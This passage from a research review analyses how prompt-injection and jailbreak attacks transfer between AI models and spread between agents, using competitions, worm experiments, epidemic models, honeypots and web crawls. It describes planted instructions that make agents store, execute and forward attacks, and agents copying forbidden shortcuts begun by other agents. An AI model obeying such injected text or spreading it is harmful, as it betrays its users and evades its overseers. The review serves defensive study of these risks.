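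The language-model results also don't isolate the effect of sharing a teacher. The team counted a model as broken without any attack if it complied with the plain request, so training that made models less likely to refuse would reduce the number of attacks needed. A useful comparison would be a pool in which every model had a different teacher. If SAR fell as much there, the cause would be fine-tuning in general.

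The experiment also gave the attacker full access to the models, which companies don't offer for models they host. The pools were small, an automated classifier labeled which answers were harmful, and the work is a preprint. It identifies the Claude teacher as Opus 4.6 in the abstract and main results but as Opus 4.5 in the introduction and parts of the appendix. The two names may refer to separate experiments, but the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

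### Transfer between commercial models

Most of the evidence on commercial models comes from public competitions that pay people to break them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in spring 2025, in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses.

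*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read, and had to make the agent take a harmful action, usually without revealing it to the user. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

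The team selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

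Those transfer rates are high, given that the attacks often failed when repeated against the model they had first worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. Dziemian and colleagues also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Even a little transfer can undo the economic benefit of dividing a market. In the earlier example, five platforms were worth $40,000 each to the attacker, too little to pay for a $50,000 exploit that worked on only one of them. If the exploit also works on the other four at a fraction x of its original success rate, it brings in

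$40,000 × (1 + 4x),

which is more than $50,000 once x exceeds 6.25%. Attacks on the strongest model easily passed that level in the competition, while attacks on a weak model might work on other weak models and miss the strongest one. An attacker may therefore have to choose between an expensive exploit that works almost everywhere and a cheap one that reaches only poorly defended platforms.

The competition probably makes transfer look more common than it is in ordinary use. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so some attacks were in effect developed on several models. They could also see the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers rarely can.

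*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much less transfer with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In a public contest, people had tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed their attacks against 14 models from eight companies. Of the 2,809 attacks on agents that could pay some recipients but not others, only 73 defeated at least one model, and one of those defeated five.

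These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Dziemian and colleagues, who tested only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. Uchibeke replayed all the contest attempts, including those that had failed. But even among the 73 attacks that defeated a model, few worked on many models.

The payment task may explain part of the difference, because each agent had an explicit list of approved recipients, which is a clearer rule than most office tasks provide. The results cover only payments. The study also tests a safeguard that Uchibeke's company develops, though a low rate of transfer does little to promote that safeguard. Two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden payments, so the average contestant's attacks may be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could transfer.

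Similar behaviour across models does not prove that they share a weakness. At one level of the contest, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to make a payment, but the money went to an approved recipient.

### Programs written separately

Long before language models, software engineers asked whether programs written by different people fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

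In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

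A model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Ghanem adapts to AI systems, explains why separate work is not enough. Some inputs are hard for everybody. If f and g are the probabilities that two programs fail on a given input, and they fail independently on that input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

average(f) × average(g) + covariance(f, g).

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, two programs each fail independently on half of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025% of them, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times more. The covariance between their failure rates can also be negative if different inputs are hard for each program, so deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

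Separate versions can still be useful. Ron and colleagues found that single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting cannot help when two of the three programs share a mistake, and nearly a third of all possible groups of three still failed on some inputs.

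Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs from different models gave 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model.

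Better models may not solve the problem. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues in which language models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

An error that two models share does not necessarily give an attacker an exploit that works on both. These experiments count any wrong output as a failure, but an attacker needs a particular result and a way to deliver the input that causes it. For example, two assistants might misread the same document, but only one might have permission to send email. The misreading would then leak a confidential file from that assistant and produce a poor summary from the other. Copied code is more dangerous in this respect because both products may contain the same flaw with the same code around it.

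Low correlation on random inputs doesn't rule out a shared exploit either. Two programs that fail together on one input in a million look almost independent in random tests, but an attacker who finds that input can use it against both every time. Attackers also look for unusual cases, where the failures of separately written programs are most often correlated. Nogueira and colleagues found that the share of pairs with correlated failures rose to 71.8% on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed.

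## Experiments on attacks that spread between AI agents

The transfer experiments tested each attack on one model at a time. An attack that spreads by itself must also make its victim keep a copy and pass it to another system. Researchers have begun to measure these transmissions, called hops, in laboratory groups of AI agents. Their results provide some of the infection rates needed for the epidemic models.

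The first demonstrations date from 2024. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread between email assistants that used incoming messages to write new ones. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, spread between models that sent each other messages directly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran in a simplified setting and never gained lasting control of an agent. They wanted to know whether a worm could gain such control in software that people actually use.

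### Infection rates in AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues ran unmodified copies of the OpenClaw agent on an isolated network. They infected the first agent by hand and tested whether it infected a second one without help. A trial succeeded only if the second agent stored the attack in its own configuration file, carried out the attacker's action after a restart, and sent the attack on in a new conversation. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of five models, three delivery routes and three harmful actions, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

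| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the attack on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The figures in the last column are higher than those in the column before it because some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the attack on. These agents show no symptoms, so their owners have little reason to look for an infection.

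The delivery route mattered as much as the model. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill from a marketplace, compared with 51% through a web page and 55% through a direct message. Against GLM-5, it succeeded 39% of the time through either the web page or the message, but 90% of the time through the marketplace. Four of the five models had marketplace success rates between 87% and 91%, which suggests that a marketplace every agent trusts can remove much of the difference between models.

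The team also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, apparently all on MiniMax-M2.5, the most vulnerable model. The chance of each further hop was 96% through the marketplace, 86% through the web page and 74% by message. Messages were the least reliable route because each agent reworded the attack and weakened it slightly. In 90 separate tests, no infected agent had removed the attack from its configuration file after five restarts.

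To test whether the worm depended on OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Hermes Agent, a separately written framework. A scanner in Hermes blocked all the original harmful actions. After the team adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on MiniMax-M2.5, against 91% by the same route on OpenClaw. They call these rates comparable, though the gap seems too large for that. Still, an attacker would only have to adapt the worm to reach the second framework, and in the economic models, easy adaptation removes much of the benefit of splitting a market.

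Sandbox isolation was the only defence that stopped the worm in every trial. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary environment and discards their changes afterwards, so the attack never reached the real configuration file. Adding written security instructions to the files that guide the agent lowered the success rate on four models from 65% to 37% at best. Restricting which commands an agent may run stopped the harmful action completely, but 70% of the agents still passed the attack on.

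OpenClaw includes this setting, but none of the 82 public configuration files the team could read enabled it. Birman and Schneider thought a monoculture helps against configuration flaws like this one.

### A projected outbreak among 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. They chose the SIS model, in which a cleaned agent can catch the attack again. In each cycle, an infected agent meets c others and infects each clean one with probability p, and owners then clear a share δ of all infections. The outbreak settles at an infected share of

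i* = 1 − [−ln(1 − δ)] / ln(1 + cp).

The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates. Otherwise this is the earlier result i* = 1 − 1/R0.

The projection sets c at 5. On MiniMax-M2.5, an infected agent then infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in its first cycle, and the outbreak nears its final level in seven or eight cycles. If owners clear 5% of infections per cycle, between 95% and 97% of agents are infected at any time, depending on the model. If they clear half, the range is 37% to 58%. The paper calls 4.2 the R0, but that figure covers only one cycle. Over an agent's whole infection, R0 is between 21 and 32 when owners clear 5% per cycle.

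Only p comes from the experiment, while the five contacts per cycle, both clean-up rates and the random mixing of agents are assumptions. Nobody measured how many other agents an OpenClaw installation contacts or how long a cycle lasts, so eight cycles might be an afternoon or several months. Clustered contacts would slow the outbreak, as in the earlier epidemic models. The projection also assumes that all 40,000 agents use the same model and default settings. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower, because human messages would dilute the attack and people might notice it.

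Even p is uncertain. It allows three attempts per contact, and with only one the rates drop to between 22% and 62%. But it also excludes agents that pass the attack on without carrying out the harmful action, and counting them would raise the figure for Kimi-K2.5 from 40% to 55%.

### What happens in a mixed population

Zhang and colleagues did not model a population with several kinds of agent, but their formula is easy to extend. The calculation below is an addition to their work and keeps all their assumptions. Suppose that only a share s of each agent's contacts is vulnerable and the rest are immune. One infected agent becomes 1 + csp infected agents in a cycle, and clean-up leaves a share 1 − δ of them. The outbreak shrinks if (1 + csp)(1 − δ) is less than 1, which means

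s < δ / [(1 − δ)cp].

If owners clear half of all infections per cycle, the attack stops spreading when s is below 50% at a success rate of 40%, or below 24% at a success rate of 84%. If they clear only 5%, s has to be below about 3% at the lower success rate and about 1% at the higher one. The table shows the share of all agents infected once the outbreak has settled.

| Vulnerable share (s) | Half cleared, 40% success | Half cleared, 84% success | 5% cleared, 40% success | 5% cleared, 84% success |
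|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 58% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | dies out | 19% | 46% | 48% |
| 25% | dies out | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| 10% | dies out | dies out | 7% | 9% |
| 2% | dies out | dies out | dies out | 0.7% |

With fast clean-up, two equally common variants are enough to end the outbreak when the attack succeeds 40% of the time, and five are enough when it succeeds 84% of the time. With slow clean-up, ending it would take 38 variants at the lower success rate and 80 at the higher one, and with only a few variants, nearly all the vulnerable agents are infected. A company trying to stop a worm like this one would therefore gain more from finding and clearing infections quickly than from adding a second or third product.

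Using several models would not produce many immune contacts, because AgentWorm worked on all five models. If a population were divided equally among them, the average success rate would be 63%, and an infected agent would infect 3.15 others in the first cycle. It would infect 4.2 if every agent ran MiniMax-M2.5, and 0.84 if there were five variants that were immune to one another's attacks. For this worm, immune contacts would have to come from sandboxing or from frameworks that nobody has adapted the attack to.

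### Spread through shared files

Many AI assistants never exchange messages but read files that other people's assistants have written. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether an attack can spread through these files. It simulates 36 settings, half in workplaces and half in private life, with three to 12 people in each. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and a fixed schedule of everyday tasks determined which assistants read and wrote which files. At the start, one file contained the attack. An assistant that read it might store the attacker's goal in memory and later write it into a new file, which could infect the next assistant that read it.

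The team ran each setting twice with each of four models, and all the assistants in a run used the same one.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Assistants that read an infected file usually adopted the attack's goal, in 69% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote, particularly those running GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. A model that is easily infected can therefore still slow an outbreak if it seldom passes the attack on.

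These results depend on an outside server under the attacker's control, which restored the full attack in each new file. A version without the server, tested on another model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a third hop in 12%. Blocking connections to unknown servers would weaken the attack considerably but might not stop it.

#### How the infections were distributed

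A separate set of 12 runs used larger groups, each with 30 assistants and three infected files. The attack reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants, and the longest chain had eight hops. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This average directly estimates the reproduction number R while most assistants were still clean. The estimate is based on only 19 to 30 early infections per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest average.

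R was above 1 partly because the researchers arranged the sharing schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor take over trivially. The estimates therefore show that the attack can sustain itself when files circulate in this way, but they are weak evidence about whether files in a real company circulate enough for that to happen.

The number of infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas an epidemic model predicts exponential growth at first. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of encounters with infected files. A group of 30 is also too small to show much exponential growth. If three infected assistants each infect 1.66 others (the average over the four models), and each newly infected assistant does the same, all 30 are infected after three rounds. Growth in a population of thousands could look quite different.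 The timing of infections also closely followed the task schedule, because nearly every infected assistant was infected at or shortly after its first task.

Some assistants spread the attack far more than others. Of the 318 that became infected, 53% infected no one, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Chance explains much of this. Each victim has only one source, so infected assistants infected at most about 0.9 others on average. Even if all had been equally infectious, about 41% would have infected no one, and the top 20% would have caused about 53% of transmissions. The rest is probably due to hubs, since the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

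In one run, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and those assistants passed the attack on to others. These direct and indirect infections made up 22 of the run's 30. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because an infected file can infect the assistant again. To reach the high clean-up rates in the projection above, owners would have to clean the files as well as the agents. The researchers suggest starting with the most widely shared files.

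#### Whether diversity would have helped

An R of 1.3 to 2.1 is far below the 21 to 32 in the AgentWorm projection. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a group of 30 soon runs out of clean members, but much of the gap comes from the number of contacts that Zhang and colleagues assumed. Diversity would be more useful at the lower values, where two or three equally common models would bring R below 1 if no attack on one worked on the others. This advantage might not last, because nobody cleaned the infected assistants during these runs, and each could have infected more others if the runs had gone on longer.

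None of the experiments tested whether an attack spreads more slowly among assistants that use different models. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers developed a separate version of the attack for each model. They do not report whether a version developed for one model also worked on another. A mix of models might block most of the attack's hops between assistants or barely slow its spread, and the transfer experiments give reasons to expect either result.

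### The cost of developing a spreading attack

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also gives rare evidence on the one-time work of developing an attack. An AI agent searched for versions of the attack that spread, and researchers occasionally redirected it. The search stopped once a version reached a second hop in more than half of its trial runs. The team counted each trial run in one simulated setting as one job.

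| Model | Development jobs | Cost of calls to the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $2 | Target reached |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33 | Target reached |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89 | Target reached |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $199 | Target reached |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $59 | Stopped because of cost |

Among the models for which the search succeeded, the most resistant required 37 times as many jobs as the least resistant and more than 100 times the spending. This supports the assumption in the economic models that a second platform can cost an attacker much more than the first. But the sums are small. In the earlier example, in which 20% of attempts succeed and each compromise earns $10, an attack that cost $199 to develop would break even on a platform of about 100 systems. These figures exclude the cost of the AI agent that ran the search and the researchers' time,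 so the true cost is higher.

The failure on Grok 4.6 is hard to interpret because about 20% of its trial runs were reaching a second hop when the team stopped the search. At a similar point, GPT-5.6 Luna had reached only about 10%, and it stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 jobs before the search succeeded. The team therefore expects a longer search would also succeed on Grok 4.6, but did not run one.

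A more general automated search for attacks can also find ones that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI system for finding attacks discovered some in simulated environments, a result OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. The agents copied the hostile instructions into their own emails and files, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, these attacks emerged while OpenAI was training its models to withstand attack. The finding doesn't include an infection rate for use in an epidemic model. OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such instructions.

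### Harmful content spreads less easily

An attack's goal affects how well it spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a mixture of goals, most of them harmless preferences or false beliefs, and then replaced them with goals that would damage security. The share of infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% on GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 98% to 91% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell more sharply, from 24% to 8% on Luna and from 76% to 39% on DeepSeek.

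In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with ideas. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one tried to convert the rest to an idea that was either mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, or harmful, such as the dominance of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected only if it clearly argued for the idea in its memory file at the end.

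The harmless ideas spread on nearly all the models tested. The idea of AI dominance spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful ideas better, though they note that the models differ in other ways too. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

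Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest. Most of the spread in the first experiment had come directly from the original agent. A success rate measured in a small, fully connected team can therefore overstate how contagious an attack is.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met briefly in pairs, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files before meeting the next agent. Some ideas survived ten hops, but their content often changed on the way. In one chain, a claim about American dominance turned into a remark about the computers the agents ran on, and it continued to spread just as well. If an attacker needs a particular action at the end of a long chain, the part of the idea that survives may be harmless. The marketplace and web-page routes in AgentWorm largely avoid this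 problem because each victim gets a fresh copy from the same source.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to mind viruses. In AgentWorm, the attack still succeeded 37% of the time against the strongest written instructions. This may be because a mind virus has to persuade the agent, and a warning can prepare the agent to resist. AgentWorm presented its instructions as a routine configuration change, and agents sometimes followed them even though the same file contained a rule against it. A warning takes little effort to add, but how much it reduces p depends on the attack.

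Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, because they are fragile, take some effort to create and are easy to defend against.

### Outbreaks that start without an attacker

Harmful behaviour may also start with an agent rather than an outside attacker. After investigators found that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that such behaviour can spread like an epidemic. In their account, one agent occasionally takes a forbidden shortcut, others see this and copy it, and the behaviour spreads if agents adopt it faster than they or their operators correct it.

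Wu and colleagues tested the copying step in 20 scenarios on four model set-ups. In the normal version of a task, agents took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they took over work in which an earlier agent had already begun a forbidden action, they carried it out in 40% to 95% of cases. Direct requests for the same harmful result succeeded less often than this, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

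With only 20 scenarios, a rate of 5% is a single case. Wu and colleagues wrote the bad beginnings with a modified model and inserted them directly, rather than letting the agents pick them up from one another during normal work. Because no agent passed the behaviour to a third agent, the experiment measures susceptibility and does not estimate R.

If the account is right, deployment scale affects how often outbreaks begin. Suppose one task in a million leads to a forbidden shortcut. A thousand agents that each do 100 tasks a day would produce one shortcut every ten days, while 100,000 such agents would produce ten a day. This increase would require no attacker and no change in the agents. Whether any of these shortcuts led to an outbreak would still depend on R.

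An outbreak also needs a way for agents to communicate, and operators may not know that one exists. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents, in which separate tasks are supposed to run independently. In mini-SWE-agent, a widely available tool, the default settings connected two supposedly separate environments to a network over which they could exchange data. The test used no AI model, and the researchers supplied the address, so it shows only that the channel exists. Turning off the receiver's network access closed the channel. A second tool, Harbor, gave each task its own network, and the same kind of direct connection failed.

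## Measurements of exposed systems and the attacks they receive

In the laboratory experiments, researchers set the number of agents and the number of attacks on each, but on the internet they have to estimate both, usually with a different tool for each. The best figures so far cover servers that run downloadable models, because anyone can scan for them. Much less is public about attacks on assistants built on hosted models.

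### What each instrument counts

An internet-wide scan sends a request to every address and counts those that respond the way a certain program would. It misses systems behind a firewall or a login page. It also counts addresses rather than machines, so a server that gets a new address every day can appear 30 times in a monthly total.

A honeypot is a decoy that records every request it receives. Because a decoy is a single system, its daily traffic is a direct estimate of attempts per system, the factor a in the formula N × a × p. The estimate covers only attacks that arrive through scans or public lists of servers, so it misses hostile documents that someone sends to a particular company's assistant. The logs also don't record why someone sent a request, and many senders are researchers or companies that index the internet.

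Scans and honeypots distort each other's results. A convincing honeypot looks like a real server, so scans count it as one. Scans also add entries to honeypots' logs. For example, a daily scan that separately requests each server's version and list of models would add 672 entries to the logs of four honeypots over 84 days.

Telemetry is a company's record of attacks on its customers, like the Symantec data that Allodi and colleagues used. The company knows how many customers it has, so it could publish the number of attempted attacks per system. But its customers may not be typical, and it records only the attacks its software recognises.

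A crawl searches web pages for hostile text. What it finds becomes an attempt only when an AI system reads the page.

### Exposed servers and agents

Ollama is a free program for running downloadable models on one's own hardware. It has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but one common installation method and the instructions in many tutorials open it to the internet.

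Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025, a peak of 16,821 in April, about 11,500 in July and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses. Half appeared on five days or fewer and 26% on only one, while about 10% appeared on at least 90 days. On an average day, 775 addresses were new and 761 disappeared.

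SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days. About 23,000 of them, or 13%, produced 76% of observations. The two studies agree fairly well. News reports that give only the larger totals make the exposed population look about ten times as large as it is on any one day. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, more recently listed nearly 20,000 Ollama servers.

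Ollama accounts for only some of the exposed systems. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites a study that found 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 programs for running language models.

The counts for OpenClaw, the agent used in the AgentWorm experiments, are harder to reconcile. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed copies grew from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January 2026. Censys searched for control pages whose titles contained either of the product's two earlier names, so it may have missed copies that already used the new one. It also couldn't detect copies that their owners reached through a private tunnel. Most of the copies it found required an access token to use.

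Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard, another security company, had found 40,214 copies on 28,663 addresses and that the number was still rising. According to an article on longform.social, the company's figure reached 135,000 in February, but Censys confirmed only 63,070 on 31 March. The two companies measured different things at different times, according to the article, so the lower figure does not show that half of the agents had disappeared.

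Because of this uncertainty, the outbreak that Zhang and colleagues projected for 40,000 agents could have half as many victims or three times as many, though the infected share would stay the same.

### Concentration of models and versions

SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families whether it counted hosts, observations or days. One compressed file format appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS calls this a "brittle monoculture" because a flaw in how models in that format process text could affect many hosts at once. But it doesn't name such a flaw, and two models in the same format can behave quite differently. Ollama is the more obvious shared component, since the study covers only hosts that run it.

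A flaw usually affects every version of a program released before the fix, so servers running different versions can share it. Xu and colleagues saw 313 versions of Ollama, the most common of which accounted for only 6.5% of observations. Yet two months after the release of a fix for a flaw that let anyone bypass authentication, 41% of the servers that reported a version were still running an older one. At the end of the study, 9% were running versions older than a fix from 2024, slightly more than at the beginning. An old version number doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the server, but the share of servers running versions older than a fix gives a better idea of how many share a flaw than the market share of any single version.

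Operators rarely updated their servers. For five flaws, Xu and colleagues rechecked at the end the addresses that were running an old version at the start. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and at most 2.9% had upgraded. The 2.9% is a share of all the original addresses, so the rate among those that remained could be as high as 8%. Some servers may also have upgraded and changed address, which would look like one server leaving and another arriving. Even so, the population became safer mainly because new servers came with newer software.

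Hosting companies could do more about this than individual operators. The ten largest accounted for 47% of the observations and could warn their customers or change the settings they offer.

### What the decoys record

The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In the first of two campaigns it identified, 62 IP addresses in 27 countries tested whether a server could be made to contact an outside address. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting bugs, because they used standard research tools, but the campaign's scale and its peak over Christmas made the company less sure.

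The second campaign came from two addresses, which sent 80,469 sessions in 11 days, or 88% of the total. They sent harmless questions addressed to at least 73 different models to find servers that would give access to commercial models. GreyNoise attributed this to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting other software. Even these sessions were only preparation for later attacks and included no attempts to break in.

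Zenity Labs, another security company, ran decoys of Ollama, OpenClaw and two other programs from 22 February to 3 June 2026. It recorded roughly 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working and about 31,000 that read its list of models. Two addresses sent about 44,000 requests. Zenity Labs acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques and that it couldn't verify anyone's intent, but it suspects a malicious campaign, partly because of the volume. The volume is weak evidence, because one automated script can send that many requests. Zenity Labs also reports that several threat databases had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

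Academic groups have published enough detail to calculate requests per decoy. Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two gave fixed answers and two adapted their answers to earlier requests. One of each kind ran on a commercial cloud and the other on a university network. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a single server that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The table also includes HIVE-AI, an earlier decoy whose results Elzer and colleagues cite.

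| Decoy | Days | Requests | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-AI, one site imitating five services | 20 | 16,682 | 834 |
| InferD, one server imitating 14 services | 56 | 24,192 | 432 |
| Ollama decoy, fixed answers, cloud | 84 | 156,169 | 1,859 |
| Ollama decoy, adaptive answers, cloud | 84 | 67,119 | 799 |
| Ollama decoy, fixed answers, university | 84 | 47,134 | 561 |
| Ollama decoy, adaptive answers, university | 84 | 20,465 | 244 |

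The four Ollama decoys imitated the same program during the same weeks, yet the busiest received almost eight times as many requests as the quietest. Much of the difference came from a few very active senders. The typical sender made two or three requests, but one address sent 63,690 to the busiest decoy, 41% of that decoy's total.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. Elzer and colleagues note that any contact with a decoy is suspicious, but that one can't treat all traffic to a public server as malicious. The attack rate in their data varies widely depending on which requests one counts as attacks.

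| What counts as an attempt | Number in 84 days | Per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 290,887 | 866 |
| A request to add, change or delete a model | 3,983 | 12 |
| A request that tried to reach private files or make the server contact another address | About 100 | 0.3 |

Almost 80% of all requests were only for information about the server or its models. Many of the requests to change a model seem to have been tests, since they named models that don't exist. The last row leaves out some hostile requests, such as attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software. It may also include some requests from researchers, because part of this traffic used the same kind of testing service as GreyNoise's first campaign.

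Hammouchi and Lenzini found a similar mix. A substantial share of their 2,342 senders belonged to known scanning services, and 71% of senders made only one request. But three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program designed to collect access keys for cloud services, all to the part of the decoy that imitated the LiteLLM gateway. Two of the addresses used a longer version of the program, which first appeared three days after the original, so somebody was still developing it. The number of attempts is 601 if every request counts separately, or three if each sender counts once. Hammouchi and Lenzini present their deployment as a test of the decoy and make no claims about AI servers in general.

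Decoys that imitate ordinary servers receive far fewer requests aimed at AI software. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes one where a search for the names of several AI products found 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April 2026, or about three every two days. Attackers looking for AI software seem to go mostly to addresses where they expect to find it.

### Prompt injections on web pages

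Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They checked the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search would have missed injections that avoided the usual phrases, which careful attackers are the most likely to write.

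The pages containing these injections belonged to only 285 of nearly 25 million sites. In a combined set that also included results from Censys and Shodan, 54 templates covered 95% of cases. Because so many people copy the same text, a model that resists the common templates is safe from most of the injections currently on the web.

Many of the injections are not attacks in the usual sense. Site operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. In the combined set of about 15,400, about 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate the reputation of a person or product, and these more closely resemble the attacks in the laboratory experiments.

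Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed injected instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. An agent that read random pages and followed 8% of injections would follow about one per 1.5 million pages. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though, and an attacker would put injections where agents are likely to read them, such as in job applications or product reviews.

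Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. Because agents read one another's posts there, a hostile post is much more likely to reach an agent than one on an average web page. Censys notes that observers soon saw agents trying to manipulate or deceive one another, although it was unclear how much of this was performance. To count attempted attacks, researchers would need to know how many hostile posts there were and how many agents read each one.

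### Flawed components in use

Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in 5,040 code repositories. The most referenced was a tiny model that Hugging Face provides for automated testing, with 976 references in 350 repositories. When the team kept only non-test Python files, 817 repositories remained. That filter also removed code in other languages, so the number of repositories that could load a flagged model in normal use is probably higher than 817 and well below 5,040.

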